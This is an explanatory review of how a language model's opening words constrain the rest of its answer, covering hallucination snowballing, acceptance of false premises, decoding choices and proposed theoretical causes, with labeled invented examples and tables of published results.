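# Early commitment in language models: how opening words constrain an answer and lock in false premises

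## What does it mean for a model to commit to its opening words?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Everything it has already written becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so the opening words of a response influence everything that follows. If they give a wrong answer or accept a mistaken assumption in the user's question, the rest of the response often supports the mistake.

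Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave one form of this the name snowballing: an early error leads a model to further errors that it would not make otherwise. Trouble with mistaken assumptions has outlived the models of that year. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that reasoning models available in late 2025 still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false assumptions put to them. (That range covers failures of every origin, so opening words may account for only part of it.)

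Researchers can measure commitment as the point after which a model's answer or stance rarely changes. They can look for that point in the text, by checking how often a given opening is followed by a given answer or stance, or inside the network, by checking whether the answer can already be predicted from the network's internal activity. The two methods can identify different points.

### One token at a time

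A model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Most English tokens are whole words, but other languages break into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

A forward pass is one run of the network over all the tokens so far, and it produces a probability for every possible next token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to "your" and "that". The program picks a token by some rule, appends it to the input, and runs the network again. If it appends "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special end-of-response token.

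Write $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the output of one forward pass. This kind of generation is called autoregressive, meaning that each token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it. Every factor after the first is therefore conditioned on $y_1$, while none is conditioned on the final token, $y_T$.

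It is tempting to see the product itself as the source of the trouble. It isn't, quite. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over sequences, and drawing tokens one by one from these factors produces each whole response exactly as often as the model's overall distribution says it should. Nothing goes missing by working from left to right. What the procedure does impose is an order of decisions. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, describe it as a coupling of generation order with output order: a model that has to print its answer first also has to choose its answer first, before any written reasoning exists to draw on. They call this premature commitment. (Masked diffusion language models, which start from blank positions and fill them in over many steps, in any order, loosen the coupling.)

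Ordinary generation never deletes a token, a limitation that papers on alternative methods emphasize. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) says that autoregressive models cannot revise a token after sampling it and that mistakes propagate forward. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) says more mildly that earlier predictions are difficult to revisit. Discussions of this limitation often conflate two claims. It is a fact about the program that tokens stay in place, but the claim that mistakes spread is an empirical one about what models go on to write, and it needs experiments. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) makes both claims and proposes checkpoints at which the system can erase a shaky stretch of reasoning and sample it again.

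Without such an addition, a model can retract a statement only by writing more: "She won it for her early novels. Actually, she never won it." The false sentence is still visible to the reader and remains in the input to every later forward pass, next to the correction.

### Choosing a token, and choosing an opening

The network gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same model with the same input gives the same string every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. The program divides the network's raw scores by a setting called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. Temperatures below 1 make the most probable token even more likely, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling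 turns into greedy decoding.

Jurafsky and Martin note that people rarely use greedy decoding with large models in practice, because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, do use it, and the choice of decoding method can change a result substantially.

A base model, trained only to predict web text, may not answer a request at all. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which a model, asked to explain the moon landing to a small child, produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Instruction tuning, which is further training on many thousands of instructions paired with responses, teaches such a model to follow requests.

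Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Current models do this by default because their developers train them to. The model generates this reasoning token by token, like the rest of its output, so the reasoning has its own opening words.

Prefilling means writing the start of a model's response for it. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains that the model continues from where the supplied text ends. Developers use prefilling to force a reply into a data format, for instance. It is also well suited to studying commitment, because researchers can choose the opening themselves. But it has become less widely available. Anthropic ruled it out for extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before replying, and Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note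 from a maker of agent software, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. Models with downloadable weights still allow it, because whoever runs them controls the input.

### When a question takes something false for granted

A false premise is a false claim that a question or request takes for granted. Linguists call any claim taken for granted, true or false, a presupposition. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) gives the example "When did the CEO admit the fraud?", which presupposes a fraud and an admission.

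The usual test for a presupposition is negation, which removes most of what a sentence conveys but leaves its presuppositions in place. For example, "It was in 1998 that she won the prize" and "It was not in 1998 that she won the prize" contradict each other about the year, but both presuppose that she won.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) applies the same test to an example about a knave and stolen tarts. It recommends trying settings other than negation as well, because with some words, such as "too", it is unclear what the negation applies to. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) use three settings in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*: negations, questions and words of possibility.

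The logicians Belnap and Steel, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* follows, hold that a question presupposes whatever must be true for it to have a true answer. If she never won, no year is a true answer to "When did she win?", and the accurate reply is to say that she never won. The encyclopedia calls this a corrective answer, and most theorists do not count it as a direct answer. A model that answers with a year, as the question invites, will therefore write something false.

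The first word of a response does not always show whether the model has accepted a false premise. Sieker and colleagues sorted replies by hand into those that reject the premise, those that accommodate it (go along with it), and those too imprecise to place. One of their questions, originally in German, asked whether the audience had possibly applauded when a left-wing politician stopped her magic show at a right-wing party's conference. There was no magic show. Meta's Llama-3-8B replied "No, there is no evidence that the audience applauded", which accommodates the premise because it denies only the applause. OpenAI's GPT-4o also began with "No" when asked about applause after a fictitious speech, but it rejected the premise by pointing out that the politician had given no such speech.

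According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who hears a question can reject its presupposition without awkwardness, but a speaker who has just asserted a sentence cannot comfortably deny what it presupposes without retracting it. People don't say, "She won it for her novels, but she never won it." A model that opens its answer with "She won it for" has put itself in the speaker's position, where it can't comfortably go on to deny that she won.

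### An invented example

This example, including the model and its numbers, is made up. A user asks, "What did she win the prize for?", but she never won it. The model opens with "She won it for" with probability 0.7 and with "She never won" with probability 0.3. It goes on to correct the false premise in 5% of the responses that open with "She won it for" and in 95% of those that open with "She never won". The other 5% of responses that open with "She never won" are similar to "She never won it outright, but she shared it in 1998."

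Both openings start with "She", so the paths part at the second word, where the model gives 0.7 to "won" and 0.3 to "never". (Suppose for simplicity that the other words of each opening are certain.) Sampling then corrects the user in

$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.95 = 0.32$$

or 32% of responses. A greedy choice of opening always produces "She won it for", and if the model samples from there on, it corrects the user 5% of the time. Greedy decoding all the way through would give a single fixed response, so on this one question the rate could only be 0% or 100%. Prefilling "She never won" gives 95%. A temperature of 0.5 at the fork alone raises the chance of "won" to about 0.84 and brings the correction rate down to 19%.

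The network is the same in every case, yet two careful researchers could correctly report 5% and 32% for the same model on the same question.

The example raises three separate questions: what made the first opening likely, how strongly that opening constrains the rest of the answer, and whether the model can still retract it.

The opening's probability of 0.7 results entirely from causes that precede the first written word. These might include the phrasing of the user's question, whatever the network has stored about the woman, or habits from training.

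Binding is how far the outcome moves when the opening changes and the question stays fixed. Here it moves 90 points, from 5% to 95%. This is a fair test of cause and effect because a given network's probabilities for the continuation depend only on the input tokens, whether the model sampled them or a researcher typed them. Comparisons across different questions are much riskier. Suppose a model mostly opens with "She never won" when the question concerns someone whose record it has learned well. Across the whole set of questions, that opening would be correlated with corrections even if the words had no effect, because the stored knowledge would produce both.

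Retraction concerns only answers that began badly, and in the example its rate is 5%. It overlaps with binding, since every retraction narrows the gap. But the 5% counts only unprompted retractions, so it is a lower bound on the model's ability to retract, which could be much higher. The model might withdraw the claim at once if the user asked for a source.

Three altered versions of the model, just as fictitious, pull these things apart.

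| Version | Opens "She won it for" | Corrects after "She won it for" | Corrects after "She never won" | Corrects overall, with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 5% | 95% | 32% |
| Better openings | 30% | 5% | 95% | 68% |
| Frequent retraction | 70% | 60% | 95% | 70.5% |
| Opening as symptom | 70% | 5% | 10% | 6.5% |

Better openings and frequent retraction lead to similar results in the last column, but they change the model's behavior in different ways. The model with better openings starts badly less often, but is no more likely to recover when it does. The model that retracts often still begins wrongly seven times in ten, and its readers then see a false statement before the correction.

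For the model in the bottom row, the opening has little effect on the answer. Prefilling "She never won" raises the correction rate only from 5% to 10%, because the model mostly continues with a phrase such as "She never won it before 1998". This suggests that the model had already encoded the win as fact while processing the question, and that its usual opening only made this visible.

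## Do models make mistakes after a wrong start that they would otherwise avoid?

To tell snowballing from a lack of knowledge, a researcher has to compare what a model writes after a wrong start with what the same model writes without one. A model that names the wrong winner of a prize will probably get the year wrong too, but both errors may occur because it has no information about the prize.

Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison in May 2023 with ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest.

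### The original experiment

The researchers built three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Questions in the first set asked whether a number is prime, and every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always Yes. The answer was always No in the other two sets. Questions in the second set asked whether a given US state had ever had a senator who attended a given college. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether some series of flights led from one city to another.

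To support a wrong answer to any of these questions, a model has to make a specific false claim: a factorization, a senator's name or a flight. The questions also take more computation than a model can do in one forward pass, so a model that answers in its first word is partly guessing.

Both models almost always answered immediately, with "Yes" or "No" as the first token in 95.67% of GPT-4's responses and 98.40% of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 averaged 16.6% accuracy and ChatGPT averaged 39.87%. Both models gave a justification for every wrong answer.

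When asked whether 9791 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered "No" and added that the number factors into 13 × 751, which is actually 9763. When asked in a new session, without the first exchange, whether 9791 is divisible by 13 and then by 751, GPT-4 correctly answered "No" both times. So it had justified its wrong first answer with a claim that it rejected when asked separately.

Zhang and colleagues counted a false claim as snowballed only if the model rejected it in the new session. GPT-4 also named Willis Smith, a real senator from North Carolina, as a graduate of Dartmouth College, which he never attended. When asked about him separately, it repeated the claim and supplied a graduation year. This claim did not count because the model made the same mistake without the wrong start.

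| Model | Questions | Wrong answers, out of 500 | False justifications rejected when asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Primes | 339 | 125 (37%) |
| ChatGPT | Senators | 153 | 98 (64%) |
| ChatGPT | Flights | 410 | 396 (97%) |
| GPT-4 | Primes | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| GPT-4 | Senators | 435 | 323 (74%) |
| GPT-4 | Flights | 442 | 417 (94%) |

The published averages over the three sets are 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. (The paper prints 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, but its own counts come to 64%, which would lower that model's average to 66%.)

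ChatGPT's results varied widely around its average. It rejected nearly all of its invented flights, which it could check against the list in the prompt, but only 37% of its false factorizations, which it could check only by doing arithmetic. Most of its false claims about primes could therefore come from an inability to do the arithmetic rather than from a wrong start.

### Could a lean towards one answer explain the results?

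The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because every question in a set has the same correct answer. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so "not prime" is a sensible guess for a model that can't tell whether a randomly picked number is prime. On a set made up entirely of primes, that guess is always wrong. When Zhang and colleagues reran the questions in March 2024, GPT-4 got 494 of the 500 primes wrong, close to the 500 it would have missed by always answering "No".

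The rejected justifications are stronger evidence. On the senator and flight questions, the wrong answer was "Yes", but models rejected the supporting claim by answering "No", so a bias towards one word can't explain both.

The primes are weaker evidence because "No" is both the wrong answer to the original question and the correct rejection of a false factor. A model that answered "No" to every question about numbers would get every prime wrong and then reject all its own factors. ChatGPT can't have been doing that, since it accepted most of its false factorizations, but GPT-4, which rejected 93%, might have been. Asking about true divisors as well would have shown whether it was, but the published tables count only false claims.

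A model's ability to reject a claim also doesn't show that its opening word pushed it into making the claim. Checking whether 13 divides 9791 is much easier than establishing that 9791 is prime. The experiment never changes the opening word while holding the question fixed, so it doesn't measure binding, the effect of the opening on the outcome. A model that already favored "not prime" before writing anything could have produced both the "No" and the false factors. Still, the flight questions in particular show that a model can write a false claim while having everything it needs to reject it, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

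### Temperature, beam search and "Let's think step by step"

All of these results came from greedy decoding, which may have passed over better openings. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60.1% to 58.5% at both settings, and GPT-4's fell from 83.4% to 82.5% and 81.7%, respectively. If correct openings had been almost as probable as the wrong ones, sampling would have picked them far more often.

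The version of the paper published at a machine learning conference in 2024 adds Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat, which answered 67% of the questions wrongly and rejected 94% of its false justifications. Its weights are downloadable, so Zhang and colleagues could also try beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. In principle, a response with the right opening could become more probable than one with the wrong opening, once the justification for the wrong answer became improbable enough. When beam search kept ten responses, errors fell from 50% to 35% on primes but rose from 53% to 73% on senators, and the average over the three question sets did not change.

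Adding "Let's think step by step" to each question helped far more. ChatGPT's error rate fell to 9.4% and GPT-4's to 3.9%, and both models answered every senator question correctly. LLaMA-2 did not improve.

Snowballing was as common as before among the few errors that remained. The paper reports a rate of 95% for GPT-4, based on only 58 wrong answers. In one response about flights, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three onward flights when it had two, and then used the nonexistent flight in its next step. When asked about that flight separately, it said the flight did not exist. A wrong start can therefore occur in the middle of a response as well as in its first word.

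The improvement was also fragile. The 2024 version combines three questions into one, for example by asking which of three states had ever had a senator from a given university. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 got 60% of these wrong and GPT-4 got 57% wrong. Zhang and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models were again committing to answers early.

In the March 2024 rerun, which used the original questions and prompt, GPT-3.5 was wrong 89% of the time and GPT-4 76%. GPT-3.5 rejected 91% of its own false justifications, and GPT-4 rejected 93%. There is no known rerun on the frontier models of 2026. Newer experiments on newer models use different questions, and some of their results suggest the opposite.

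### Replacing the first wrong fact

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) ran the missing test, changing the early error while keeping the question the same. They put 200 obscure factual questions to three models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and the much smaller ALLaM-2-7B. They collected 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They prefilled each of these answers up to the error, replaced the error with the correct fact, and let the model continue.

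The share of answers with a later false claim fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. None of the original answers had corrected itself.

Sadi and colleagues also tried inserting a *different wrong fact*, which worked just as well. With it, 61% of the continuations were free of errors, against 55% with the correct fact, a difference well within chance. When they asked the original questions again in a fresh session, the models answered 2 of the 111 correctly. The continuations did depend on what came before them, but these results don't cleanly confirm snowballing, because the first error had rarely displaced a right answer that the models would otherwise have given.

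This doesn't contradict the 2023 result. Sadi and colleagues asked the original question again, whereas Zhang's team asked about the supporting claims, and a model may be unable to answer a question but still able to reject a bad argument for a wrong answer. Models also rarely get these questions right, so there was little knowledge for a wrong start to override. In addition, the researchers selected these answers because they had gone wrong, so almost any disturbance might have led to fewer errors on a second attempt. They acknowledge that their design can't rule this out.

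Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write short biographies, falsified the first sentence of each, and let the model continue from there. In one example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day. The second sentence was slightly less accurate than in the unaltered biographies (91.5% against 92.0%), but the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate overall (91.2% against 90.8%).

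The difference may be that a wrong start does the most harm when the next sentence has to justify it. After writing "No, 9791 is not prime," a model has to name a factor, and any factor it gives will be wrong because 9791 is prime. After giving a wrong birth date, it can still describe the person's films and marriages correctly. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

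Justifying an earlier mistake can't be the only cause, because errors also lead to more errors when there is nothing to justify. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100, counting a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models became. This held even for very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors.

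The researchers deliberately caused these mistakes, which the models would otherwise avoid. But the mistakes occurred across a long conversation rather than within a single response. The effect also disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

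(The word "snowball" now covers other things as well. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) applies it to errors handed from one AI agent to the next, and *MM-Snowball* (2026) to conversations about an image in which the user brings up an object that isn't there. In both, the error can come from outside the response.)

### Errors in long answers

Most real answers contain many claims and no single yes-or-no verdict. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied such answers from the open model families Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3. A Claude model with web search split each response into claims and labeled each claim as supported or unsupported.

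One measure compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often it follows a supported one:

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{next unsupported} \mid \text{this one unsupported})}{P(\text{next unsupported} \mid \text{this one supported})}$$

A relative risk of 1 would mean that one error does not make another more or less likely. To avoid comparing easy topics with hard ones, Chakrabarti used only responses that contained both kinds of claim. The relative risk was 1.08 for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network, the usual measure of size) and rose steadily with model size to 1.71 for the model with 8 billion.

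The ratio rises from the 1.7-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion one because the larger model makes fewer errors after a supported claim, which shrinks the denominator. In the smaller model, 48% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with 68% of those that followed an unsupported claim. In the larger model, the rates were 29% and 50%. The gap is about 20 points in both, so these rates don't show errors spreading more strongly in the larger model. The ratio also doesn't rise steadily with model size under greedy decoding. It peaks at 2.14 for the 4-billion model and is 1.79 for the 14-billion one, although that check used only 32 prompts.

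Errors could also cluster without causing one another. A model may have little information about one period of a person's life, and so get several claims in a row wrong in a biography. In GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues found only a weak correlation (about 0.1) between an error in one claim and an error in the next, and no correlation with errors in later claims. But they found that longer biographies were less accurate, with 94.5% of claims supported at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. They attribute this decline to the model using up the facts it has learned well. When they asked for 200 words on each of two topics instead of 400 words on one, accuracy rose by two to three points.

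Cause and effect therefore need an intervention, and Chakrabarti devised an unusual one. It relies on a second, stronger model, which the paper calls the oracle, running alongside the one under test. For each candidate next token $x$, the disagreement between them is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

where $p_M$ is the probability from the model under test and $p_O$ the probability from the stronger one. A large positive value marks a token that the model rates much more highly than the stronger model does. Averaged over the tokens the model might pick, $\delta$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average of its square splits into two parts:

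$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p_M \parallel p_O)^2}_{\text{average disagreement, squared}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\delta]}_{\text{its spread}}$$

Chakrabarti calls the spread "risk". When it is high, the model might pick a token that the stronger model also rates as likely or one that the stronger model rates as very unlikely, so a lot depends on which token is sampled. The spread can't be calculated from the model's own probabilities alone, because it depends on $p_O$.

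An invented example shows what the intervention does. Suppose a model is about to write a year and has three candidates.

| Candidate | Model | Stronger model | $\delta$ | Model after halving the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.41 | 0.21 |
| 1950 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 1984 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.10 |

$\delta$ has an average of 0.34 and a variance of 1.05. The intervention shifts probability towards tokens whose $\delta$ is close to the average, and adjusts the result to keep the average at 0.34. In this example, it halves the chance of the wild guess, 1984. It also more than halves the chance of 1949, the stronger model's top answer, so the procedure is not just copying that answer.

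The program narrowed the variance wherever the model gave unusually low probability to the stronger model's top-ranked token. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74%, depending on the model. For Qwen3-14B it fell from 22% to 9%, and for OLMo-3-7B from 61% to 39%. Response length barely changed. Widening the variance did not produce this improvement in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which is good evidence that the improvement came from narrowing it and not from disturbing the text at random.

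It is less clear how strongly this supports snowballing. The program intervened at 16 to 48 tokens in a typical response of about 256, so it may have prevented many errors separately, even if none of them resulted from an earlier one. A second experiment addresses this by intervening only on the words between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors.

But that experiment included only pairs whose second claim was already unsupported, so the comparison rate was 100% by construction. In the 8-billion-parameter model, half the claims that follow an unsupported one are supported anyway. Resampling alone might have produced a supported second claim in a similar share of pairs, and the experiment has no condition that tests this.

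The samples are also small, with about 20 responses for each Qwen3 and OLMo model in the main experiment, and Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The method needs the stronger model at every step, and anyone who has one could ask it the question directly. Chakrabarti presents the figures as an upper limit on what such control could achieve, not as a usable way of generating text.

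### Are bigger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti opens the paper by claiming that "Bigger language models are less reliable." The claim is based on a measure called degradation, the *relative* rise in unsupported claims from the start of a response to its end. The abstract reports that degradation grows by up to 39 times with scale. That figure comes from FActScore, a benchmark of biographies, where degradation is 5.8% for Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and 229.6% for Qwen3 with 32 billion.

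The relative rise in error rate depends heavily on the starting rate. A model that starts out wrong 97% of the time can hardly get worse, while one that starts at 14% can triple its error rate. Multiplying the published starting rates by the rises gives approximate error rates at the end of a response.

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Supported overall |
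|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97.0% | 1.6% | 99% | 8.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95% | 13.4% |
| 4 billion | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92% | 28.1% |
| 8 billion | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69% | 47.5% |
| 14 billion | 15.8% | 127.2% | 36% | 67.2% |
| 32 billion | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45% | 65.1% |

The largest model's error rate rises fastest in relative terms, but even near the end of a biography, where it is least accurate, it is far more accurate than the smallest models are in their opening claims. In percentage points, the error rate rises by about 26 for the 4-billion model, 27 for the 8-billion, 20 for the 14-billion and 32 for the 32-billion, with no clear trend by size. A simpler straight-line fit in the paper's appendix shows the steepest rise in the 4-billion model.

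The headline claim is better supported among the largest models. The 32-billion-parameter model ends its biographies with more unsupported claims than the 14-billion one, although the margins of error overlap. On WildHallucinations, a benchmark built from things that real users asked chatbots about, the same calculation shows that about 85% of the 32-billion model's claims at the end are unsupported, compared with 70% for the 14-billion model. The larger model is also less accurate overall on this benchmark, with 37% of its claims supported against 42%. On LongFact++, however, which covers many more topics, overall accuracy rises with every increase in model size.

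All these models ran with thinking switched off, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. It is still unknown whether answers from today's frontier models decay in the same way.

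## Why do a model's earlier words bind its later ones?

There are four main explanations for why a model's text stays in line with what it has already written. They could all be true at once, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training text is coherent | Binding appears in base models, before any instruction tuning |
| An immediate answer gets only one forward pass | Wrong openings are most common on questions that take many dependent steps |
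| The model counts its own words as evidence | Binding is strongest when the model is unsure, and getting better at predicting human text doesn't remove it |
| The model rarely sees its own mistakes in training | Binding weakens after training on those mistakes |

The forward-pass explanation covers only how a wrong opening arises. The other three concern what happens after it.

### Coherent training text

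People who begin an answer with "No, because" almost always go on to give a reason for "No". A model trained to predict their text learns to do the same.

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, use a formula that makes this more precise. It treats the probability of the next token as an average over complete responses:

$$p(x \mid I) = \sum_s p(x \mid s)\, p(s \mid I)$$

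Here $I$ is the input so far, $x$ is a candidate for the next token, and $s$ ranges over the complete responses that could follow. The opening word narrows the range of $s$. Once the model has written "No", every response that begins with "Yes" drops out of the sum, and most of those that remain support "No". Probably only a few retract it, because writers usually delete a mistake instead of leaving it in and correcting it afterward.

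If this is right, binding shouldn't depend on instruction tuning, and one comparison supports that. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct worked solutions to school math problems but changed the last line to state a wrong answer. The base version of Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning therefore can't be the main source of this behavior and may even reduce it.

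The coherence explanation fits almost any outcome, which is a weakness. In Garcia's altered solutions, the steps contradict the last line, so a continuation can't agree with both. Coherence alone doesn't determine which one the model will follow.

### One forward pass for a hard question

A model that answers in its first word has one forward pass to work out the answer. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit on what transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, can do in one pass.

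A transformer has a fixed number of layers. A longer input gives each layer more to do in parallel, but it doesn't add layers, so the number of steps that can build on one another stays the same. Merrill and Sabharwal compared this with a circuit, a network of simple gates whose depth is the longest path from an input to the output. They assumed that the numbers inside the transformer have a precision of $O(\log n)$ bits, where $n$ is the number of input tokens. Under that assumption, a circuit with three properties can reproduce the whole forward pass:

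- its depth is constant, however long the input
- its size grows no faster than some power of $n$
- its gates can count, for example by checking whether at least $k$ of their inputs are on.

The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$. The proof uses a "uniform" version of the class, in which one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. Solving systems of linear equations lies outside this class unless $\mathsf{TC}^0$ equals $\mathsf{P}$, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the two classes differ, as most complexity theorists expect, no transformer of this kind can solve every such system in one pass. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends this limit to transformers with far higher precision than those used in practice.

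For any given transformer, the theorem guarantees failures only once the input is long enough, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that a model may easily solve the same kinds of problem when $n$ is small. The snowballing experiments used lists of 12 flights and primes below 20,000. There are only 2,262 such primes, and a large network could memorize them. So the theorem doesn't show that those questions were too hard for one pass. Better evidence is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 became much more accurate when they reasoned step by step before answering.

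Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the theorem also stops applying once a model reads its own output. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to that case and proved that any fixed number of forward passes is subject to the same kind of limit as one. A 20-word preamble before the verdict therefore doesn't remove the limit, but reasoning that gets longer as the problem grows can.

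He and colleagues tested this on a task where the theory gives exact predictions. The model has to multiply a sequence of elements, in order, from a mathematical group with 60 members. For this group, no fixed-depth computation does better than guessing once the sequence is long enough. Small transformers that wrote out the running product after each element solved every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers erased these running products and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the same as guessing.

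They also erased the reasoning of open reasoning models on two sets of competition math problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the theoretical limit for those problems, so a model trained to answer them immediately might do better.

The one-pass limit can make a wrong opening likely, but it doesn't explain why a model then defends it. Each later token gets another forward pass, and GPT-4 could reject the false factors it had given for 9791 when asked about them separately, so something else must keep the model from withdrawing a wrong answer.

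### Counting its own words as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind described a possible cause in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), before chatbots were in wide use. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, which don't include what the expert was told.

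When the model only observes the expert, it correctly infers that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. When the model has to choose and has no information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being in the box it picked, although the real probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

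The same mistake can occur with words. In this invented example, a model gives a claim a 0.3 probability of being true. In its training text, people asked about such claims write "Yes" with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The model imitates them without knowing the truth, so it writes "Yes" with probability

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

Suppose "Yes" comes up. If the model reads the word as it would read a person's, Bayes' rule gives

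$$p(\text{true} \mid \text{“Yes”}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

This would be correct if a person had written "Yes", because the person might have known something. But the model chose the word using only the 0.3 it already had, and it has learned nothing new by writing it. The right calculation treats the word as the model's own action, which the notation of causal inference marks with "do":

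$$p(\text{true} \mid \text{do}(\text{“Yes”})) = 0.3$$

The error can also compound. If the model then writes a supporting sentence and treats it as equally strong evidence, its belief rises from 0.79 to 0.97. If the model had started with "No", its belief would have fallen to about 0.05.

Averaged over the two openings, the belief is still 0.3, so the problem is consistent with the fact that generating text token by token reproduces a model's overall distribution exactly. As a group, the model's responses look like those of many informed people, some confidently saying "Yes" and others "No". But the model's "Yes" is right 30% of the time, while the people who say "Yes" with the same confidence are right 79% of the time because of what they know.

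A model that treated its own words as actions would still take them into account. In the formula that Ortega and colleagues give for language models, the next word depends on all the text so far, but the model's own words don't change its belief about the hidden facts. A model that gave the claim a low probability would therefore still do so after opening with a mistaken "Yes", and it might well correct itself, as a person might on finding the same mistake in their own answer.

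Ortega and colleagues ran a small simulation with five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The simulated expert knew the best machine and played it in 60% of rounds. An imitator that didn't know which machine was best played 20 rounds per run. When it counted its own plays as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of those two, it played the same bad machine 19 times and won five times in total. When it treated its plays as actions, it moved towards the best machine in all three runs. These six runs only illustrate the mathematical argument, which doesn't depend on them.

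The size of the effect depends on how much information the model already has. With a starting belief of 0.01 instead of 0.3, the same "Yes" raises it only to 0.08. Ortega and colleagues expect the difference to be small when the input determines the answer and large when it is ambiguous. The flight questions are harder to explain this way because the prompt listed every flight. They fit only if an answer that the model hasn't yet computed counts as missing information.

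A more serious complication is that some of a model's own words *should* count as evidence. If it multiplies 13 by 751 and writes 9763, its next step should rely on that result, which it may not have had before. The experiments by He and colleagues show how much accuracy can depend on such intermediate results. A model that gave its own text no weight would lose the benefit of writing out its reasoning. It should give less weight to a guess than to a result it has worked out, but the two can look identical in the text.

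### When a bad start corrects itself

Yan and colleagues also treat a model's own text as information, but they expect it to help. They argue that a human-written prompt is slightly unfamiliar to a model because the model writes differently from people. At the start of a response, the model therefore relies on general habits from training, which can bias it. As its own text accumulates, the context becomes more familiar and the model follows the prompt more faithfully.

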